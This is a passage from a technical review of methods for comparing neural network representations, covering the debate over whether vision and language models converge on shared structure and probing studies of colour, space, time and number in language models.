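It also requires knowing which structure to subtract. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed two systems that process the same simple features differently. In one, the similarity of two items depends on the straight-line distance between their features, and in the other it depends only on the angle. The two dissimilarity matrices were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles whose distances and angles happened to be correlated, but the correlation was low for dogs and aeroplanes, whose distances and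 angles were not. The systems were the same in both cases, so both scores partly reflect how the experimenters picked the items. A high score is more convincing if it recurs with a second set of items, chosen so that rival explanations predict different distances.

### Do high scores go with shared function?

Even when a similarity score isn't due to chance, noise or shared inputs, the two systems may not work alike. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed judging similarity measures like medical tests, by their sensitivity and specificity. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore other changes (specificity).

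To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of the last layer of the language model BERT one by one, starting with the smallest. This made a linear readout less accurate at classifying sentences as positive or negative. They counted the change as detectable once the measured difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between two networks with different starting weights. CKA crossed this threshold only after 97 per cent of the components had gone, when accuracy had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent (guessing gives 50). Procrustes distance crossed it at about 85 per cent of components and an accuracy of 70, and projection-weighted CCA at about 55 per cent and an accuracy of 75. But projection-weighted CCA lacked specificity. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two networks that differed only in their starting weights than between the seventh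 layer and any other layer it was compared with in the same network.

A larger benchmark measured how well differences in score track differences in accuracy. The table gives rank correlations for the language models. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger distance always goes with a larger difference in accuracy.

| What varied between networks | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
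|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Positive and negative sentences | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Positive and negative sentences | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed of the final training | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random seeds of all training | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Random seeds of all training | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

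Procrustes distance is the most consistent of the three, though no measure does well in the last two rows. Ding and colleagues did not expect correlations near 1, since layers can differ in many ways that a single task does not reveal. But correlations of about 0.1 mean that two layers can score as similar even when their networks differ substantially in how they handle unfamiliar problems.

CKA can fail in the opposite direction too. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that moving a single item is enough to destroy it. Compare a layer with a copy in which one pattern **x** has moved further and further away. Linear CKA then approaches

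(1/(n − 1)) × (‖**x**‖²/the mean squared length of all patterns) × √(participation ratio),

with all lengths measured from the centre of the original patterns. For an item of typical length among 1,000, in a layer with 16 effective dimensions, the limit is 4/999, or 0.004, although 999 patterns are identical. If the item moves in a direction that the next layer's weights ignore, the network's output does not change at all. Moving a large group of items has a similar effect, and can leave two classes just as easy to separate as before. Outliers can raise CKA as well. Two otherwise unrelated layers score close to 1 if the same item is extreme in both, and Davari and colleagues cite a finding that a few dominant items caused the high CKA between late layers of very large networks.

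Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. As they did so, they checked whether a linear readout could recover what the animal was doing, such as whether it was attending to the colour or the motion of moving dots. In one data set, CKA came close to its maximum while the readout from the adjusted numbers was still less accurate than the readout from the real recordings. Linear regression without safeguards against overfitting had the same problem.

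They explain this by replacing one principal component with noise. If λₖ is its variance, CKA drops from 1 to about

1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ².

Suppose a layer has two components, with variances 9 and 1, and the smaller one carries the task variable. Replacing the smaller component with noise leaves CKA at 81/82, or 0.99, but the angular Procrustes score, which converts Procrustes distance into an angle and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, drops to 0.71.

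No single threshold separates good scores from bad ones. Cloos and colleagues looked for the similarity score at which the readout's accuracy had risen 90 per cent of the way from chance to its level on the real recordings. In one data set, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 in that data set and about 0.8 in another. Readers can therefore infer little from a CKA of 0.8 about whether a model encodes the relevant variables, unless someone has calculated what a score of 0.8 requires for those data.

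Later work has extended these tests and repaired some of the faults. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, compares scores with differences in networks' predictions and checks whether measures can sort networks into groups that the researchers deliberately made different. The triplet and quadruplet indices from Soares and colleagues (2026) limit the influence of outliers, and calibration by shuffling corrects for width and the search over layers. Even with these repairs, a high score alone is not evidence of shared function, because two systems can agree on most distances and differ in the few that matter for a task.

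### Rankings that change with the measure

Researchers often use similarity scores only to rank models, for example by how closely they resemble a brain area. A ranking does not need a meaningful zero, but it still depends on the measure. Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks of several designs with recordings from two areas of monkey cortex. Which networks were most similar to the recordings depended on the measure, as did whether most networks scored better or worse than baselines made from altered versions of the recordings. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*, that the choice of measure can change which models appear most brain-like.

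Some of the disagreement between measures is predictable. Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once and found that, in the data set they examined, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. A model that ranks first on CKA alone may therefore match only the largest components of the recordings, which a researcher can check by also computing the Procrustes score.

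## Which grade of structure do trained networks share with one another?

Since 2024, several research groups have argued about whether neural networks become more alike as they improve. They compared many of the same networks on the same 1,024 items but reached conflicting conclusions, largely because their measures depend on different relations among the items.

### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the shared representation would recover the things that cast them.

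Their main measure was neighbour overlap with ten neighbours per item. Among 78 vision models, those that succeeded at more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. To compare vision models with language models, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then counted the neighbours that each image shared with its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

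Even so, the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is about 16 times chance, but on average more than eight of an item's ten neighbours still differ between the two models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

Their theoretical argument predicts much more than shared neighbours. It imagines a world of separate events, in which images and texts each record every event in their own one-to-one way. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from randomly paired ones. Under suitable conditions, its patterns for two observations a and b end up with the dot product

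f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is 1.39. One-to-one recording preserves these probabilities, so a learner trained on images and another trained on texts arrive at the same dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels out of the distances, so all the distances match.

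The hypothesis in this form is therefore about metric resemblance, but Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that its main evidence concerns only neighbours.

Real images and texts are not one-to-one records of the same events. A short caption omits most of a picture, and no picture clearly conveys a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept this and suggest that the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the similarity scores.

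### The Aristotelian reply

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) on the same 1,024 items. They calibrated each pair's best score against shuffled items to correct for the higher chance scores of wide and deep networks. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability before and after this correction.

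| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence on a shared global geometry. They called this the Aristotelian hypothesis and described it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since matching distances guarantee matching neighbours but not the reverse.

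Gröger and colleagues also found that the distances between close items did not agree. Their evidence was that RBF CKA with a small bandwidth showed no similarity after calibration. This is fairly weak evidence. With a very narrow kernel, shuffled items score almost as high as correctly paired ones, so the measure can miss real agreement.

### Separating scale from distance

You et al. objected that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways, so the contrast between them could reflect either one. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA covers all pairs of items and depends on the sizes of their similarities. To separate the two differences, they added spanning-tree overlap, which covers the whole set of items but ignores the sizes of distances, and versions of both overlaps that also require distances to agree.

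Spanning-tree overlap and neighbour overlap were both significantly above chance for all 204 pairs of models. The two scores were strongly correlated across pairs (rank correlation 0.968), and both generally rose with model size.

The versions that require distances to agree weight each shared neighbour or link by exp(−|log dˣ − log dʸ|/τ), where τ is the tolerance for differences in length. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, their logarithms differ by 0.095, so the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01.

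The table gives average calibrated scores as a share of the scores without any distance requirement. The last two columns give the average rank correlation between neighbour overlap and model size within model families.

| Tolerance | Neighbour overlap kept | Spanning-tree overlap kept | Correlation with language-model size | Correlation with vision-model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
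| 1 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Lowering the tolerance reduces every weight unless the two lengths are identical, so the percentages would fall even for two very similar models. If the differences between the logarithms follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16, the average weight is τ/(τ + 0.16). That gives 86, 38 and 6 per cent at the first three tolerances, almost exactly the figures for neighbour overlap. The distances between shared neighbours therefore seem to differ by roughly a sixth, which is far more than a tolerance of 0.01.

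The capability trend is better evidence, because a rank correlation does not change when all scores shrink by the same factor, yet this one fell. For spanning trees, the correlation with size dropped even further between tolerances of 1 and 0.0001, from 0.65 to 0.13 for language models and from 0.85 to −0.17 for vision models. You and colleagues compared these drops with those from every possible reassignment of sizes within the families and found that all the observed drops were significant.

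At the strictest tolerances, however, noise could also flatten the trend. With an overlap of 0.15, two models share about 1,500 of 10,240 neighbour relations. If only 0.08 per cent of that score remains, the weights of these relations add up to about one. The results at a tolerance of 0.1 are more informative because the weights still add up to about 600. At that tolerance, the correlation with language-model size had already fallen from 0.91 to 0.38, but the correlation with vision-model size had barely changed. So the evidence that larger models don't converge on distances is stronger for language models than for vision models.

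You et al. found the same result in 143 pairs of video and language models. They also found it when they replaced straight-line distances with distances adjusted for the local spread of the patterns.

### What spanning trees add to neighbours

You et al. call spanning trees global because a tree connects all the items. If four items lie at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, linking each to its nearest neighbour produces two separate pairs, while the spanning tree also links 1 to 5. But a tree does not record distances across the whole space, and most of its links can be short.

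Shi and colleagues prove that, without ties, a spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up at least half of the tree. In the example, they are two of the three links. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared were nearest-neighbour links. Spanning-tree overlap was only 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as the overlap of single nearest neighbours. The close correlation that You and colleagues found is therefore to be expected, because the two measures count many of the same relations.

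The other links, which bridge groups of neighbours, are better evidence of larger-scale agreement. They matched more often than chance in 93 per cent of the pairs at middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement increases with model size, so the claim that the networks converge on these links rests mostly on nearest neighbours.

### Does the trend in CKA really disappear?

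The Aristotelian hypothesis also depends on the finding that calibration weakens the trend in CKA. Shi and colleagues argue that the method for calibrating the best of many layer pairs can produce this weakening by itself. The chance level of neighbour overlap is the same for every layer, but that of CKA rises with a layer's effective number of dimensions. The layers with the highest chance level therefore set the calibration threshold, even if other layers match better.

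For example, suppose a small language model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.20. Its calibrated score is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If a larger model scores 0.45 but has a threshold of 0.30, its calibrated score is 0.15/0.70, or 0.21. The larger model therefore scores higher before calibration but lower after it.

Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with the vision models.

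| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as CKA, but in Pythia it grew more slowly. Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, and calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06. The trend in ordinary CKA also kept its direction after calibration when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end.

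These results reopen the question of global convergence but do not settle it. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on only three model sizes. The BLOOMZ trends at middle layers also reversed when Shi and colleagues normalised the length of each pattern but no longer clipped extreme activations. The correlation with model size went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend in shared neighbours, on which the two hypotheses agree, is not entirely certain.

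### Tests on larger datasets

With only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two models can agree on that neighbour only because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a car. In a large collection, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. Both are reasonable neighbours, but they don't match.

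Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with an OpenLLaMA language model on collections of up to 15 million captioned images. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours for each item fell from 0.135 on the original items to 0.008 on the largest collection. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so having more items to choose from does not by itself explain the fall.

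When the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, but 1 per cent of a collection of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours. The neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues called local are therefore quite broad, and the agreement that remained after their calibration may reflect categories such as cars or birds.

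A smaller study by Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with between 256 and 16,384 images. Each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, compared with a half for unrelated models. The overlap fell by about 14 per cent for pairs of vision models and by less than 1 per cent for language models that differed only in their random seeds. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of these falls to neighbourhoods shrinking as items are added. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' explanation that vision and language models share broad neighbourhoods much more than narrow ones.

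Koepke and colleagues also used Spearman RSA, which compares the full rank order of distances. On photographs from 1,000 categories, two vision models from different families scored about 0.82, and two from the same family about 0.95. Scores between vision and language models were only 51 to 58 per cent of the level for vision models with RSA, but 83 to 92 per cent with CKA. CKA is higher because it depends mostly on the largest components. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest components of each model, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

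Six language models ranked the distances within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the smaller components are not just noise. Poor captions do not explain the whole gap between vision and language, because longer captions stopped helping at about 100 to 250 words.

The tendency of more capable language models to be more similar to vision models may also have limits. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones that outperform those in the original study. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the recent models' better performance did not come with the greater similarity that the original trend predicted. On two benchmarks closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued.

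### Partial ordinal agreement

Nearest neighbours and spanning trees depend only on the rank order of distances, so agreement on them is partial ordinal agreement. It is not topological in the strict sense, because a homeomorphism can reorder the distances and so change both the neighbours and the trees. You et al. derive their trees from persistent homology, a topological method, but the derivation uses only the merging of separate pieces into one. Every finite set of items becomes a single piece at a large enough linking distance, and two trees differ only in which items they link.

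Two networks could in principle rank all distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in an idealised model, where two contrastive learners with different training objectives learn the same order of distances. If one learns the squared distance D, the other learns 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. This function rises steeply at first and then levels off. The two learners would have perfect neighbour overlap, but their CKA would stay below 1 however much data they received.

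Trained networks differ by more than a nonlinear rescaling of their distances. Shi and colleagues predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight-line formula and then allowing any increasing function. If the networks differed only by such a rescaling, the increasing function would have removed all the error left by the straight line. In the 136 pairs of vision and language models, it typically removed only about 0.1 per cent of the total mismatch or less. The ranks of the distances also differ, so the networks share neither the metric grade of structure nor the full ordinal one.

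*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026), a small study, also counts against a metric match. It compared the neighbour graphs of one vision model and one language model on 1,000 captioned images. The graphs had similar amounts of variation at each scale, but the directions of that variation did not line up. They would have lined up if one space approximately preserved the distances of the other.

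Two language models, or two vision models, can share most of the rank order of distances. A vision model and a language model share mainly broad categories and some of the relations between those categories.

### Resemblance to each other and to the world

Suppose two networks learn about the four events from the same textbook, which misdates event C to year 6 instead of year 3. Both might place the events at 0, 1, 6 and 7. They would match each other perfectly at the metric grade, but neither would match the real dates. Even C's nearest neighbour would be wrong, since it is B in reality but D in the textbook.

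If two networks both match the world's distances exactly, they must match each other, but the reverse does not follow. Agreement between networks is evidence of a common cause, and that cause may be their training data. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement about categories is "expected from overlapping internet data". Huh and colleagues mention that researchers tend to build systems that imitate human reasoning and suit the available hardware, which could also make networks alike even if very different ones would work as well.

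The idealised argument of Huh and colleagues connects the shared representation to the world only if the data record events as often as they happen. Newspapers report a much larger share of plane crashes than of car crashes, so the frequencies in their text differ from those in the world even if every report is accurate. Two models trained on such text could converge on how often events are reported. Even if the data did record events as often as they happen, the models would share a measure of how often events occur together, which need not match how similar the events are or how far apart they took place.

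Landau and Keren (2026) conclude in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to, and that their similarity depends on the test items as well as the models.

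Testing whether the structure that networks share also resembles the world requires a dissimilarity matrix from the domain itself, such as measured distances between cities or the true intervals between dates. Comparing more networks with one another cannot settle the question, because they may all have learned from the same biased sources.

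## Which grade do language models share with colour, space, time and number?

Researchers know the structure of colour, space, time and number independently of any network, so they can compare a language model's activations with the domain itself.

### Colour names and colour space

CIELAB is a standard colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Equal distances correspond approximately to equal visible differences, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared this space with the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. Their prompts mentioned colour terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), they used RSA and linear probes (also called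 linear readouts). Williams describes the match as modest but statistically significant. Abdou and colleagues considered a complete isomorphism unlikely, because colour terms do more than denote colours and many things besides perception shape language.

In the newest replication, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, one of which also processes images. They used names that people had given to colours, from "dark green" to "shark skin". They averaged each model's activations over the words of a name, then computed RBF CKA with CIELAB at every layer. The table gives results for the five text-only models. The first two columns of scores come from random samples of 122 English names, and the last two from a comparison of names with and without a basic colour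 term such as "red".

| Model | Best layer | Final layer | Best layer, with basic term | Best layer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

In the samples of 122 names, the best layer for Llama, Mistral and Qwen was layer 0, where the model has looked up a vector for each piece of text but has not yet combined them. Shared words could therefore explain part of the match. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, so their averaged vectors are similar whatever the model has learned about colour, and the two colours are usually similar too. Names with basic colour terms share words more often, which could explain some of their advantage.

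The low final scores may be partly chance. For example, two unrelated similarity matrices for 122 items would have an average CKA of 0.08, the same as Qwen's final score, if their effective dimensionalities were 4 and 25. Loyola and colleagues report near-zero scores for shuffled and random baselines, but the chance level rises as the sample shrinks.

They describe CKA as a test of which colours are close to each other rather than of precise distances. But CKA depends on the sizes of distances, so a score of 0.25 is evidence against a metric match but doesn't show how well the ranks agree. Their linear probes did much better, sorting colours into warm and cool with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral, but that task requires only a boundary between two regions, not the distances within them. Only 12.5 per cent of 120 correlations between accuracy and measures of alignment were significant,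 so the link between geometry and performance is fairly weak.

### Maps and dates from linear probes

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the Llama-2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures, and works of art and entertainment. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name or headline and fitted linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from them. The table gives results for the largest model (70 billion parameters) on items not used to fit the probe. R² is the share of variance that the probe predicts. The error is the proportion of other items whose predicted positions lie closer to the correct point than the item's own prediction, so guessing gives 0.5.

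| Items | Number | R² | Error | Error with the whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 (country) |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 (state) |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 (borough) |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 (century) |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 (decade) |
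| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 (year) |

Nonlinear probes were hardly more accurate than linear ones, so a weighted sum of activations can recover the information. But this does not show that distances in the whole activation space match distances on the map, because a probe uses only the directions that help its prediction.

Suppose a layer has one axis for an event's date and another for its type, with battles at 0 and treaties at 20. Battles A and D date from years 0 and 7, and treaties B and C from years 1 and 3, so the patterns for A, B, C and D are (0, 0), (1, 20), (3, 20) and (7, 0). A probe that reads the first axis recovers every date exactly. Yet A's nearest neighbour is D, the event farthest from it in time, and the Spearman correlation between pattern distances and time intervals is only 0.31.

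A perfect probe establishes a metric match for only one linear projection of the activation space. In the whole space, two patterns whose dates differ by t must be at least t/‖**w**‖ apart, where **w** is the probe's weight vector, but they can be much farther apart. The topology may not match either, because events at nearly the same time can have distant patterns, as A and B do.

Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Perception-Physics Paradox* for vision models that process satellite images of cyclones. They call a representation structurally isomorphic to a physical system if it equals a linear function of the system's state plus a small error. A linear probe must succeed on such a representation, but its success doesn't prove that the representation is structurally isomorphic. In the example of battles and treaties, the type of event moves the patterns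 by 20 units, which is far too much to count as a small error.

The geography may also come from the probe rather than the model. Gurnee and Tegmark imagine a model with a separate feature for membership of each country. All countries could then be equally far apart in activation space, but a probe could still place every city at the centre of its country by using the countries' latitudes and longitudes as weights. To test this, they held out one country at a time, and the probes placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction from others but not at the right coordinates. They regard this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, because a hierarchy of regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

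They also fitted probes to only the largest principal components. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true coordinates rose much faster than R². The largest components therefore seem to put items in roughly the right order, while recovering exact positions requires more components. This order is the order of items along a coordinate, which is a weaker property than the rank order of the distances between them.

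### Distances along a curve

A probe can recover dates from a model's representations even if those representations don't lie on a straight line. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that a model represents a continuous feature on a curve or curved surface, and that distances along it match distances in the feature's domain.

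Their argument begins with patterns scaled to length 1, for which the squared straight-line distance between two patterns is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Suppose that for nearby values of the feature, this similarity is about 1 − cd², where d is the distance between the values in the domain and c is a positive constant. The squared distance between the patterns is then about 2cd², so the distance is about √(2c) × d, which is proportional to the distance in the domain. The length of a path is the sum of many short steps, so path lengths are proportional too, even if the similarity of remote values doesn't follow this rule.

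For example, a layer might space the years 1900 to 2000 evenly around five-sixths of a circle of radius 1, so that 1900 and 2000 almost meet.

| Years apart | 10 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance along the curve, in ten-year steps | 0.52 | 1.04 | 2.59 | 3.11 | 5.18 |

The match is metric when distance is measured along the curve. In a straight line, 1900 is as far from 2000 as from 1920, so even the rank order of the distances is wrong.

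Modell and colleagues tested the idea on three sets of items. They estimated distances along the curve by linking each pattern to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest path through the links. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the order along the curve was almost perfect, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. But recent years were more spread out, so equal intervals did not take up equal lengths. Path lengths matched differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, much better than differences in calendar years, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the nine years from 1990 to 1999 take up more of the curve than the thirty from 1900 to 1930. GPT-2's curve therefore matches calendar time topologically but not ordinally.

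The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the calendar scale failed, and any smooth curve without branches matches some rescaling of time exactly. Their result is still informative because the formula is simple and its one constant is independently motivated.

In one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, days of the year formed a loop, and path lengths along it correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Cosine similarity did not track long intervals, which the theory allows. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the evidence for matching distances was weak. For both days and colours, Modell and colleagues had to discard all but the first few principal components, although the remaining ones often had clear structure. The metric match for days therefore holds along a curve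 in a selected part of the space.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such curves might arise. They found that how often two months or two years appear together in text, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. In simple word-embedding models, this arranges the months in a closed loop and the years along a rippled curve, as in larger language models. The slowest wave in the years' curve rises from one end of the period to the other, so a linear probe can use it to estimate the date roughly, and faster waves make the estimate more precise.

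Their idealised theory implies a different grade for straight-line distances. If the dot product of two years falls as exp(−t/σ), where t is the interval and σ sets the rate, the squared distance is 2 − 2exp(−t/σ). This always rises with t, so ranking pairs of years by distance gives the same order as ranking them by interval. With σ = 2, the distances between the four events from years 0, 1, 3 and 7 run from 0.89 to 1.39, so the longest is 1.6 times the shortest, whereas the longest interval is seven times the shortest. The theory also gives equal intervals equal distances throughout the century, which does not fit GPT-2's stretched recent years.

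The two theories also conflict at very short intervals. With exponential decay, distance grows with the square root of a short interval, so each halving of the steps along the curve multiplies its measured length by √2, and the length grows without limit. Modell and colleagues require distance to be proportional to the interval. Dropping the fastest waves removes the conflict, which may partly explain why their match appears only in the first few components.

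Modell (2026) reanalysed Gurnee and Tegmark's data in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, using a probe that learns which functions of a date or location a weighted sum of the model's activations can predict. In the smallest Llama-2 model, the most predictable function of time was nearly the year itself, but others separated the decades. For places, some functions picked out individual American states. A linear probe can therefore recover many properties besides coordinates, as one would expect if the model bends the timeline and the map through many dimensions.

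Modell then tested whether the model uses the curve for time. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he added a vector for a chosen year to the activations at the end of the title. The model became more likely to give a release date within two years of that year. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and disappeared by layer 20.

### Compressed numbers

For numbers, the grade depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) presented Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity". He compared the distances between the patterns for these numbers with two dissimilarity matrices, one based on the differences between the numbers and the other on the differences between their logarithms.

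In Llama's best layers, Spearman RSA was 0.93 to 0.96 for differences between logarithms but only 0.51 to 0.69 for plain differences. The logarithmic scale also fit better at every layer in the second half of both models. On this scale, 1 is as far from 10 as 100 is from 1,000, and 10 is farther from 20 than 500 is from 700. The scale preserves the order of the numbers but not equal steps or the rank order of the differences.

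When numbers are compared by their ratios, the match is close to ordinal. It falls short of metric because a linear formula based on the logarithms explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variance in distances, even with an added constant. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found similar compression after reducing the activations to one dimension.

Linear probes can succeed even when the encoding is logarithmic. Cacioli cites a study that concluded from probes that the encoding is linear, and argues that a smooth logarithmic curve is straight enough over short ranges for linear probes to work. A probe can also succeed because its target is the logarithm of the number. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes on this target in Mistral-7B. The probes reached an R² above 0.998 on synthetic text but only 0.51 on scientific papers, where numbers play many more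 roles.

Cacioli also found logarithmic patterns for durations and lengths, but this evidence is weaker. The durations ranged from one second to one year and used different units, so a layer that only grouped durations by unit and ordered the units by size would show some of the same pattern. In fact, equal durations in different units were less alike than different durations in the same unit. Both models also performed at chance when asked which of two durations or lengths was greater.

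Even for numbers, the layers with the clearest geometry were not the ones that most affected comparisons. At layer 5 of Llama, changing activations along the magnitude direction shifted the model's answers about four times as much as changing them along random directions. At layer 23, where RSA was highest, the ratio was only 1.2.

### Circles for the last digit

Models also encode numbers periodically. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the vectors for the numbers from 0 to 999 vary with each period, and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model tested. A period of 10 places the numbers on a circle where 7, 17 and 27 share a position. Like the torus of grid cells, this circle gives many members of the domain the same position, so telling them apart requires something else, such as the compressed number line.

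A peak alone is weak evidence of a usable circle, because it requires only that the average vector for numbers ending in 7, say, differs from the averages for other endings. The individual numbers can be so scattered around these averages that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10, but a linear probe could not recover the last digit from it at all. For the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall number frequencies, the peaks remained but the probe's score fell to chance.

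The circles are compatible with Cacioli's logarithmic line, partly because the numbers he tested could hardly have revealed them. Of his 17 numbers above 9, every one except the number 15 ends in zero, so almost all of them occupy the same position on a circle of period 10. A sample of consecutive numbers would give the last digit more influence on the distances and could lower the match with a logarithmic scale.

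### Temperature words and rank order

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model arranges related domains in similar ways even when they lie far apart in activation space. The main example compares 18 expressions for water, from "ice" to "boiling water", with temperatures in Celsius. The researchers built a vector for each concept in Gemma-2-2B by subtracting average activations on texts without the concept from those on texts with it.

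They then computed "moves", the differences between pairs of vectors in the same domain. For example, the move from icy to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. They measured the cosine distance between every pair of moves within each domain, and compared the two resulting matrices with Spearman's coefficient.

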